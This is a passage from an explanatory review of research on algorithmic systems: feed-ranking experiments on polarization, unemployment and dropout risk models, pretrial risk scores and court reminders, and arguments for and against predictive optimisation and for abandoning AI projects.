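Two research teams tested chronological feeds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to switch consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. They paid users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, regardless of which they had used before, so some people switched in each direction.

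Two other teams kept the platforms' ranking but used a browser extension to rearrange some of the posts before participants saw them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices. If a post expressed at least four of them, the extension moved it down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added more such posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X.

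All four teams measured affective polarization, meaning hostility towards the other political party. The last two used a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Participants and length | Political attitudes | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram users, up to three months | No detectable change | Substantially less time |
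| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 1,206 X users, seven weeks | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no change in polarization | Engagement up by 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 3,759 X users, seven weeks | No detectable change | Engagement down by 0.06 standard deviations, possibly by chance |
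| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down | 727 X users, ten days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts added | 529 X users, ten days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues: average of five rankings | 9,386 users of three platforms, six months | Gap between feelings towards own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit, 19 more on X |

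A company that stops ranking posts by engagement may not show people anything better. Guess and colleagues found that showing posts in chronological order on Facebook and Instagram did little to reduce polarization. It reduced uncivil content on Facebook but showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another reason why switching an algorithm off may have no effect. X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. A new objective may therefore fail to undo what the old one did. However, the people who began on the chronological feed were the minority who had opted out of X's default, and they may have been easier to influence than those who began on the algorithmic feed.

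Ranking against hostility slightly changed people's feelings. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree change to two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, where the yearly rise is only about 0.6 degrees. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially if their feeds had extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

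The evidence for bridging in particular is thin. The ranking most like Polis used a language model to choose posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value, and it had no clear effect on polarization by itself. Promoting posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning had a clear effect only when the ranking also demoted insults and outrage. Adding news from reliable sources worked about as well. The estimates for all five rankings point towards less polarization, and the differences between them may be due to chance.

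An extension also can't show what would happen if a whole platform changed. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects then, because politicians and journalists would write posts to suit the new ranking. That is plausible, but people could also learn to write posts that merely sound compassionate, which would make the new objective a worse proxy.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated an entire platform, using language models as users who could only post, repost and follow one another. Even this simple network developed echo chambers, a small elite that received most of the attention, and outsized influence for extreme users. Six reforms, including bridging algorithms and hiding the counts of likes and reposts, brought only modest gains. If real people behave like these simulated users, much of the trouble comes from how they share and follow, and a better ranking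 objective would have only a limited effect on it.

### Whether a new objective is a new purpose

Nabavi and Browne treat a move from maximising engagement to maximising "social cohesion" as a change of purpose. They also argue in their preprint that if a company cares only about engagement, tweaking its algorithms will have "no direct impact" on the spread of misinformation. The experiments by Piccardi's and Stray's teams did not test misinformation, but they count against a broader version of that claim, because they reduced polarisation a little while the platforms' business models stayed the same.

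There is a good argument that a new objective is a new purpose. Whatever the owner's motives, a feed that promotes what both parties value does something different for its users from one that promotes whatever gets the most replies. Stray and colleagues call a new ranking algorithm a "structural" change because it could alter what politicians and journalists gain by being divisive. The quantity an algorithm maximises is also much like a goal, and Meadows ranked a system's goals among the strongest places to intervene.

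The opposite argument is that a company still uses the feed for the same purpose if it sells advertising and adopts bridging because users stay just as long. It has found a less harmful way to pursue that purpose. Stray and colleagues rely on this when they argue for adoption, stressing that bridging need not conflict with the engagement-driven business model. Polis isn't evidence that a company would change its purpose, because it has no advertising to sell and organisations use it to consult people on particular questions.

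The second view seems closer to the truth, and it suggests a practical test of whether the company keeps the new objective when it costs money. On X, users of the new rankings spent more time on the platform, so adopting them would reveal little about the company's purpose. On Facebook, users spent less time, and a company that kept such a ranking after seeing its revenue fall would give much better evidence that its purpose had changed.

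By the same test, the health-care manufacturer's new label did not necessarily change the system's purpose. The care programme was already supposed to help patients with complex needs, and the label brought the algorithm closer to that aim. But the manufacturer kept cost in the index alongside health, presumably because its customers also wanted to save money. Choosing how much weight to give each is a decision about purpose, even though it looks like a technical setting. The earlier decision to predict anything at all is also about purpose, and some critics of AI systems would reverse it whatever the label.

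## Changing what is done with the output

An organisation can keep using the same model to predict the same quantity but change what happens to people with high scores. This is a pathway change. Most people never see their score and notice only its consequences, such as a phone call, a place on a course or a night in jail.

### One prediction, opposite uses

Several public employment services use a model to estimate how likely a newly unemployed person is to stay out of work for a long time. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) compares two ways of using the estimate. The service in Flanders, Belgium, uses it to contact the people at highest risk first. Austria's service planned to sort jobseekers into three groups and concentrate on the middle one. People with very good or very poor prospects would get only limited support, on the argument that expensive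 courses would make little difference to them.

A jobseeker with a very high risk score would therefore get an early call in Flanders and very little help in Austria. If the model overestimates someone's risk, the Flemish service makes a phone call it could have left until later, while the Austrian one might withhold a course that would have helped. The Austrian model had an input for caring duties, which lowered the predicted chance of finding work and counted only for women. That input could lose a woman her place on a course under the Austrian plan, but it would move her up the queue under the Flemish rule. A fairness test of the scores alone would give the same result in both places.

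Courts have a similar choice. If a defendant seems likely to miss a hearing, a judge can order detention or set bail, or the court can text a reminder the day before.

### More help or better predictions

An organisation that uses a model to allocate help has to decide whether to spend extra money on the model or on the help itself. In a hypothetical city with 10,000 jobseekers, 1,000 need coaching to find work. A coaching programme offers 500 places to the jobseekers with the highest model scores. The model's precision (positive predictive value) is 40 per cent, so the programme reaches 200 of the 1,000 people who need coaching.

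With a better model, precision might rise to 50 per cent, and the programme's 500 places would reach 250 people in need. Alternatively, the city could keep the old model and double the number of places to 1,000. Precision would fall, say to 35 per cent, because the extra places would go to people further down the ranking, but the programme would reach 350 people in need. With only 500 places, even a perfect model would leave half of those in need without coaching.

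Costs could reverse the choice. If each place costs €1,000 a year, doubling the places costs €500,000 and reaches 150 more people who need coaching, at about €3,300 each. The better model reaches only 50 more, so it is better value if it costs less than about €167,000 a year. The city should also consider that doubling the places raises the number of people who get coaching they do not need from 300 to 650. This matters little if they can decline, but more if they lose their benefits for not turning up.

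Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives this comparison a general form, the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from slightly expanding access / gain from slightly improving prediction

The steps in the invented programme are larger, but the same calculation gives 150/50, or 3. The city should add places unless they cost more than three times as much as the better model.

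Perdomo derives the ratio for two standard statistical models. Let α be the share of the population that a programme can serve, and γ² the share of the variation in people's benefit that the predictions explain. If the benefit is a quantity that follows a bell curve, such as extra years of life, the ratio is γ/α. A programme that can serve 5 per cent of people, with a model that explains 4 per cent of the variation, has a γ of 0.2 and a ratio of 4. If the benefit is all or nothing, such as getting a job, the formula becomes

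√(1 − γ²) / α^(1/(1 − γ²))

where γ² now refers to an underlying score that determines whether the person benefits. With the same figures, this ratio is about 22.

A better model raises the first ratio because a planner with better predictions can give each extra place to someone who will gain more from it.

These formulas assume that the planner knows the costs and can estimate directly how much each person would gain, which is hard in practice. They also apply only when a programme would benefit a large share of the population but has too few places, so they don't support expanding a punishment. If the invented benefits office hired more inspectors and stopped payments during every check, it would stop more correct payments. A better model would be worth more there, because it would flag fewer correct payments as well as find more incorrect ones.

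### Finding the long-term unemployed in Germany

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, applied the ratio to records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They assumed that an employment office wants to interview as many as possible of the people who will be unemployed longest. They trained a model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015. The model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical of such predictions.

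About 15 per cent of the spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term. An office that could interview 10 per cent of jobseekers would find 28 per cent of the long-term cases, and one that could interview 25 per cent would find 56 per cent. If 1,500 of 10,000 jobseekers were long-term cases, 1,000 interviews would find 420 of them and 2,500 interviews would find 840.

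Expanding capacity also has diminishing returns. Finding three-quarters of the cases would take about 4,000 interviews, and the last 1,500 would find only about 285 more cases. That is a rate of 19 per cent, hardly better than choosing people at random.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared interviewing another 10 per cent of jobseekers with improving the model so that it explained another 10 per cent of the variation. For the trained model, extra interviews found more of the people who would become long-term unemployed, across the range in which employment offices usually work. They call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because improving it helps most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is already nearly perfect and the office has just enough capacity to interview everyone at risk.

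They also tried a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. Depending on capacity, it was 1 to 8 per cent worse at finding high-risk jobseekers than the complex model. An office could make up the difference with more interviews, and caseworkers could see why the tree had selected someone.

The study measures how many people an office finds, not how many get jobs. It treats an unnecessary interview as harmless, and simulates a better model by shrinking the errors of the existing one. Each office also has to supply its own cost figures. An office that can cheaply improve its model by linking two databases it already holds may well be right to do that first.

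### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

Since 2012, Wisconsin has given its schools a model, the Dropout Early Warning System, that estimates the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and the size of the school. Counsellors use the scores mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The model worked, and researchers later checked what happened to the students.

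In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 students. The system's risk scores sorted students well. Nearly 97 per cent of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of those it labelled high-risk.

To test whether the label helped students, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares students just above a cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the label. They estimated that a high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 per cent, so the warnings may have done nothing or may have helped a good deal.

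The method also measures only the effect of the label on students near the cut-off. If a school helped everyone around that point equally, or helped nobody, the comparison would show no effect. The state advised schools to start with high-risk students but did not require it. About two-thirds of schools logged on regularly, and login frequency did not seem to explain the result.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. Wisconsin is so segregated that, within any one school, a student's race and test scores are weak predictors of whether they will graduate. Five schools account for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Choosing students by the characteristics of their school and district would have identified a group at least as suitable for help, at lower cost and as soon as they enrolled.

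This argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If some tutoring works only for students who are about to give up, individual scores could still be useful. The researchers also caution against applying the result to places like New York City, where people of different backgrounds are distributed differently. But The Markup (2023) quotes Perdomo calling the school-level approach "much more actionable". A state that knows which schools are struggling can send them money and teachers, whereas a counsellor with a list of students can offer only what the school already has.

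Staff often can do little for the people a system flags. KQED reports that at some schools an early warning system flagged so many pupils for absence that staff could not begin to meet their needs and focused on the most severe cases. The advisers at the Ontario college would have had the same trouble if the model had flagged half the new students.

Canbolat's *Early Warning for Whom?* studied the effect of such flags in one school district. According to Education Week (2024), attendance improved significantly among flagged students from high-income families, but not among those from low-income families. Canbolat's explanation is that poorer students more often miss school because they have jobs or look after siblings, which a call home does not change. An accurate and evenly applied warning can therefore widen a gap if only some families can respond to it.

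Randomised trials have had mixed results. In a trial in 73 American schools, published by the Institute of Education Sciences, an early warning system reduced chronic absence and course failure after one year but had no effect on the other outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a more encouraging six-year trial at Georgia State University, where advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. This result shows that a university can improve graduation when it has staff to act on student data, but the trial tested the advising and the data together, so the contribution of the predictions is unknown.

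### Fairer scores and a wider gender gap

A model's owner might hope to make help fairer by making the scores fairer. Zezulka and Genin simulated this approach with Swiss records from 2003. In those records, 43.6 per cent of unemployed women and 39.7 per cent of unemployed men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

They estimated how well each of six kinds of programme worked for each person. They then ranked people by risk and, in that order, gave each person the most effective programme that still had room. In some runs they constrained the scores to satisfy "equal opportunity", which requires the model to identify the same share of the women who will become long-term unemployed as of the men who will. The table shows the results under the Flemish rule, which puts the people at highest risk first.

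| Places in programmes | Risk scores | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded in 2003 | None used | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Same number | Unconstrained | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Same number | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | Unconstrained | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

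The constraint made the gap harder to close because women really were at higher risk. To make the scores more equal, it lowered women's estimated risk, so women got fewer of the places on the best courses. A second constraint, which requires similar scores for women and men overall, had a similar effect.

Women still did better under every version than in 2003. With the original number of places, the constraint raised women's long-term unemployment by half a percentage point and lowered men's by slightly less. With five times as many places, it raised women's rate by about one point and lowered men's by about the same amount. These effects are modest compared with that of the extra places, which lowered long-term unemployment for both groups by three to six points.

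The result also depends on high scores leading to help. Under a rule that withheld courses from people with high scores, lowering women's scores could have helped women. Zezulka and Genin simulated an Austrian-style rule, which gave priority to people in the middle of the risk range. It left the same overall share of people long-term unemployed as the Flemish rule and a slightly wider gender gap, so they found no efficiency gain from passing over those at highest risk.

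An office that spends its whole budget on predicting risk can still send people on the wrong course, because programmes differ in their effects. Vocational and computer courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. Assigning people to courses that suited them, rather than at random, lowered overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points without changing the number of places.

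These results come from a simulation, which assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both caseworkers' choices and people's chances of finding work. It also assumes that a course works just as well when five times as many people take it. That would be wrong if the course mainly helps graduates get ahead of other applicants for the same jobs.

### Scores, reminders and the end of cash bail

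Kentucky's judges were already seeing risk scores when they decided what would happen to defendants between arrest and trial. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the scores and made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason.

In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculate that releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Stevenson's evaluation of the law found only a small increase, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Because she compared decisions before and after the change, she could show whether judges changed their behaviour but could not fully separate the effect of the scores from that of the law's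 other reforms.

In New York City, about 40 per cent of people with a summons for a minor offence, such as drinking in public, were missing their court date, which led to an arrest warrant. The summons form gave the date near the bottom and mentioned the warrant only on the back. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) describes how the researchers worked with the city to move both to prominent places on the front.

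Police officers started using the new forms at different times, mostly as their old pads ran out. The researchers compared the last people to get an old form from each officer with the first to get a new one. With the old form, 47 per cent of people missed their court date. The new form reduced that share by 6.2 percentage points, or about 13 per cent.

They then randomly assigned people who had given a phone number to receive either three text messages or none. Among those who got no messages, 37.9 per cent missed their date. Messages of any kind lowered this by 8 percentage points, and the most effective version, which described the consequences and suggested making a plan, lowered it by almost 10.

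Text messages are cheap enough for a court to send one to everybody, so it does not need a risk score to predict who will forget. The programme was limited because only 11 per cent of people had given a phone number, a problem that a clerk or a police officer could do more about than a data scientist.

The text trial assigned messages at random, so of the three approaches it gives the strongest evidence that a change to the pathway caused the result. But it covers minor summonses, for which people are not normally held before trial. *Text message reminders for court appearances reduce warrants and pretrial incarceration*, the press release for a later trial, reports that reminders to public defenders' clients in California also reduced the number who went to jail before their trials.

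Fishbane and colleagues also found that the public tends to think people miss court on purpose, and that this belief reduces support for reminders and increases support for punishment. Prosecutors and defence lawyers are more likely to think people forgot.

In September 2023, Illinois ended cash bail and restricted detention before trial, as Olson and Stemen (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Implementation and Impact of Illinois' Pretrial Fairness Act*. A judge may still look at a risk score but may not detain someone because of the score alone.

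Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice, which is evaluating the law, found that jail populations fell more in the first three months than past trends would have predicted. *A year after end of cash bail* (Hancock, 2024) reports that the centre's first-year analysis found lower jail populations and no change in the rate at which people missed court. Reported crime fell, though opponents had feared it would rise. David Olson, who co-directs the centre, told the Washington Examiner that this did not mean the law had reduced crime, and that the fall might have been larger without it (*Illinois experiment eliminating cash bail hasn't shown crime spike one year in*).

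More recent figures are less encouraging. The Chicago Reporter found in 2026 that the population of Cook County's jail, which serves Chicago, fell by just over 14 per cent after the reform but had since risen above its earlier level. Racial disparities persisted. In April 2026, WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* reported that Loyola researchers had found the county detaining people more often than other counties under the same law.

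The law applied to all of Illinois at once, so no part of the state can serve as a comparison. A jail can also fill up because police make more arrests or cases take longer. The Cook County figures therefore do not prove that the reform failed, but they show no lasting reduction in the number of people held there. Even if the number stays high, the law has removed inability to pay as a reason for holding people.

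### When staff ignore the score

Kentucky's experience is common. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. They warn that staff who disagree with a reform's aims can undo it by ignoring the tool, however good its predictions are.

Overrides may also introduce a bias that the scores lack. The Intercept (2020) describes research from Kentucky in which judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

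Some of officials' reluctance to follow the scores is reasonable. The Kentucky assessment, for example, counted people without a permanent address as high-risk. A judge who learns that such a defendant is staying with a sister near the courthouse has a good reason to depart from the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an article on how judges use these tools, notes that a score that misrepresents the risk can undermine the legitimacy of the official who relies on it.

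An agency can learn which kind of override it has by recording the reason for each one and what happened afterwards. The record will be incomplete, since nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have come to court. But it would at least show whether judges were treating the same moderate score differently for Black and White defendants.

### When help becomes surveillance

Help that replaces a punishment often requires watching people. Some defendants in Cook County wait for trial at home on electronic monitoring, which is better than jail but can still make it hard to keep a job or visit a doctor. The Illinois reform guaranteed people on monitoring two days a week when they could leave home for everyday tasks. Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring* found that the success of this and related reforms varied considerably.

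Schools can run into the same problem with less severe consequences. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction stigmatises students however accurate it is, and likens it to surveillance that institutions present as support. The comparison seems too harsh for a counsellor who offers a struggling student free tutoring. It fits better if the school keeps the risk label on the student's record, or if teachers expect less of anyone who has it. The Wisconsin researchers' proposal to direct help to schools instead of individuals would avoid some of this, since no child would need a personal risk score.

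Whether people accept help depends largely on who else learns what the helper finds out. If the invented benefits office sends flagged claimants an adviser who must report every mistake to the inspectors, a sensible claimant will refuse the visit. The office could let people refuse without penalty, and bar the adviser from passing on honest mistakes that the claimant agrees to correct. Neither rule requires changing the model, but the office would have to give up some of the money it might have recovered.

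## Deciding not to build, and withdrawing a system in use

Some systems would remain harmful or useless no matter how their owners changed the model, its target or the help that follows a high score. An organisation can decide not to build such a system, which Chappidi and Singh call non-development, or stop building or using one it already has, which they call abandonment. Chappidi and Singh don't treat either as good in itself. Abandonment can end a project that never worked, but it can also end a well-designed one that ran into practical trouble.

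### Four tests before building

An organisation must first establish that it can measure the outcome it cares about. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) borrows the idea of validity from the social sciences, where a test is valid if it closely reflects what its designer means to measure. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers often train the model on whether police arrested past defendants again. Police arrest people of some races more often than others, even for crimes that people of all races commit at similar rates, so a model that predicts arrests well can still predict crime badly. Coston and colleagues argue that validity has to come before fairness, because a team that does not know what its model predicts will struggle to judge whether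 the predictions are fair.

A proxy can do reasonably well on this test. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse use a model that estimates the risk that a child will later go into foster care. That outcome depends partly on the county's own decisions, so it might reflect officials' habits as much as danger to the child. The developers checked whether children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury, and found that they were. This is useful evidence because hospitals treat injuries whatever the county has decided, but it is of little help in judging how well the model predicts neglect that causes no injury.

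The system also has to work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues classified the ways AI systems fail to work and urged organisations to think harder about what a system can actually do. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tool that the American company Epic released in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hundreds of hospitals installed the tool before a 2021 study put its AUC at 0.63. Epic later replaced it with a version that used different data and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. A hospital that had tested the original version on its own past records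 might have found the problem before relying on the tool.

A system can pass both tests and still serve an aim its owner should not pursue. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes owners who valued automation because human staff had "too much empathy" to raise tenants' rents or cut patients' hours of care. A more accurate model would only make the rent rises more effective. Wang and colleagues suggest that the justification should be stronger when a government runs the system, when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the system imposes burdens rather than offering opportunities. Defendants, for example, cannot choose another court, whereas rejected job applicants can usually try another employer.

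Finally, there may be a simpler way to get the same result. The invented benefits office could rewrite its confusing form, and a court can send reminders. When an organisation does need a score, a formula staff can work out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, found that complex models did only slightly better than simple ones, and kept the simple ones because people could interpret them.

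Coston and colleagues turn some of these concerns into an outline for discussion, and add the question of whether the model will stay reliable as its setting changes. They object that a checklist of steps to complete before release assumes there will be one, a fault it shares with the toolkits that assume a project already exists. In their outline, they include the question of whether a model is appropriate in the setting at all.

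### The argument against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that what they call predictive optimisation has such persistent flaws that organisations should presume against using it. The term covers systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. An example is a college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a fixed test score would not count, nor would training a model to imitate the college's past admissions officers. The definition also leaves out some well-known systems, such as software that predicts which places will have the most crime and, arguably, Amsterdam's welfare model, which assessed applications as they stood rather than predicting a future outcome.

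They illustrate the idea with an invented state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects fewer accidents and more teenage drivers. But address and wealth turn out to predict risk, so some families move to richer neighbourhoods to get their children a licence. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy, and the model works less well than they hoped. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to dispute.

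Wang and colleagues identify seven such flaws in real systems. The table gives one of their examples for each.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, which extra help will not prevent |
| The target differs from the aim | A model that predicts a salesperson's sales ignores how that person treats customers and colleagues |
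| The training data do not match the place of use | A pretrial tool used data from 300 American jurisdictions; in some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common, so courts detained too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, a risk score for defendants with access to 137 facts about each person, did about as well as a simple model that used two |
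| Performance differs between groups | When base rates differ, adjusting the model cannot remove every gap, and it leaves the causes of the difference alone |
| People cannot contest the result | Defendants could not correct errors in the criminal records that COMPAS used |
| People change their behaviour | A proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant, which gave younger people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys |

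The last example is also a case of non-development, since the concern about patients' incentives was one reason that the kidney proposal failed.

Wang and colleagues argue that the known remedies for several of these problems tend to remove what made the system attractive. Developers could run experiments to find out which decisions help, but for a loan they might wait years to see who repays. An agency could explain every decision and review every appeal, but it would need more staff, which would reduce the promised savings.

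Their evidence comes from a search of 387 articles, reports and web pages, which produced 47 possible examples. They chose eight with serious consequences, looked for all seven flaws in each, and found at least some evidence in all 56 combinations. In 34 of these, including all seven for a life insurance model, the evidence was partial or circumstantial. They attribute this mainly to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible, but the gaps in evidence mean that the pattern is better established for COMPAS than for the private products. They did not check whether the loan officers, judges and recruiters that such systems replace have the same flaws.

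Wang and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof to developers. At present, campaigners usually have to show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues would make developers answer 27 questions first, and refuse permission to those who could not. Their 2023 draft called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 published version says that its problems cause it "to fail on its own terms". They accept that the standard can be lower when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

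### Whether people do any better

Inzlicht's *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* replies to *AI Snake Oil*, a book by two of the critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Inzlicht argues that people also discriminate, mispredict and fall for tricks, so predictive AI should be compared with current practice, which is usually worse. Applicants can fool a hiring algorithm by arranging books behind them in a video interview, but a friend of Inzlicht's with perfect eyesight once wore glasses to an interview to look smarter. Like Mullainathan, Inzlicht thinks that bias is easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person.

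A century of research supports part of this reply. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men considered for parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess gave each man one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Two prison psychiatrists also classified the men and, unlike the points system, could answer "uncertain". Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time for the two psychiatrists, and 86 per cent for the points system. Predictions of a violation were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51 per cent for the points system.

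Later reviews found the same pattern. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared 136 predictions made by people and by mechanical rules. The rules were clearly more accurate in 46 per cent of the comparisons, about as accurate in 48 per cent, and clearly less accurate in less than 6 per cent.

Recht thinks the way researchers score predictions makes this result almost inevitable. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper and 30 of them will miss court. A rule predicting that everyone will appear is right 70 times. A judge notices something unusual about 20 of the defendants and predicts that those 20 will miss court. If nine do, the judge has real insight, because chance would give six. But the judge is right about only 68 of the 100 defendants, two fewer than the rule. To beat the rule, the judge would have to be right about more than half of the 20. Recht does not conclude that institutions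 should automate everything. The result applies only when a question has a few possible answers, a machine can read the data, and people agree to judge decisions by their average success.

Much of this research concerns simple rules, some of which a clerk could apply by hand. It therefore gives good reason not to rely on intuition, but weaker reason to buy a complex product. Individual products can also lack the usual advantage over human judgment. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did.

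Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, and that their decisions are often still biased. These differences matter most when a decision requires a moral judgment, which an average success rate does not capture.

The two sides also disagree about lotteries. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing lots among applicants who meet a minimum standard when places are scarce and nobody can predict who will do best. Inzlicht ridicules deciding parole by pulling names from a hat, but Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail. Inzlicht also says that any minimum standard already involves prediction, but a standard can simply require that a student be able to follow the course. Inzlicht accepts that a lottery may make sense where prediction is very poor, perhaps for research grants.

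This leaves less disagreement than the titles suggest. Inzlicht also wants rigorous tests to show that a system improves on current practice. The dispute is mostly about what to do until someone has run them. When a decision can take away people's liberty or income, Wang and colleagues have the better case, because the developer usually has the data and the money to run such a test, while the people affected may not know the system exists.

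### Why organisations drop AI projects

Arguments about legitimacy may have little to do with why most projects end. Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries, of which 143 mentioned a response such as a suspension or withdrawal. They excluded 52 of these because AI was not really involved or the owner had only changed the system or had brought it back. The remaining 91 abandonments make up about 4 per cent of the database.

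Of the 91 cases, 77, or 85 per cent, came after the system was in use. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81. Pressure from users, campaigners or the press was a factor in about half, and legal concerns in about two-fifths. A lack of resources was a factor in only four.

These figures reflect public scandals more than AI projects in general. People add a system to the database because it has caused harm or controversy, and a project that a team drops early rarely makes the news. Reporters may also not know an owner's private reasons for abandoning a system. When Stanford University took down its language model Alpaca, which critics had faulted for spreading misinformation, the university publicly cited the cost of maintaining the model as a factor.

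To find cases that drew less public attention, Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who build or oversee AI systems. Respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns figured in three of these 17 cases, trouble during development, such as poor data or weak performance, in 14, and a lack of money, time or expertise in nine. The sample is small and was recruited through professional networks, so the exact proportions mean little. But the contrast with the database is large, and it makes sense that projects which fail early do so for different reasons from projects that cause a public outcry.

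One team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations at sea, but gave up while still defining the problem, partly because it had no direct way to measure the outcome. Another team, which tried to find fraudulent users of cryptocurrency, had a similar problem because it lacked reliable records of who was guilty. It had already built a model and was retraining it when it gave up. The second team could have stopped sooner, since checking whether it could measure fraud would have taken a few meetings.

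Most respondents knew of no formal process in their organisation for deciding whether to go ahead. One had warned a client that a language model might invent details when extracting information from leases, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". In three other cases, the team gave up its own system partly because buying one was cheaper or easier. This counts as abandonment, although the organisation may end up using a similar tool that it understands less well.

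Chappidi and Singh conclude that people who want to stop a harmful project should also talk about its costs. A manager unmoved by a privacy objection may listen to an estimate of the cost of a lawsuit or of collecting enough data. This is sensible advice for an engineer who needs an effective argument quickly. It won't help against a harmful system that is cheap and runs well, and a manager persuaded only by the budget may revive the project when money becomes available.

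### Six phases of a withdrawal

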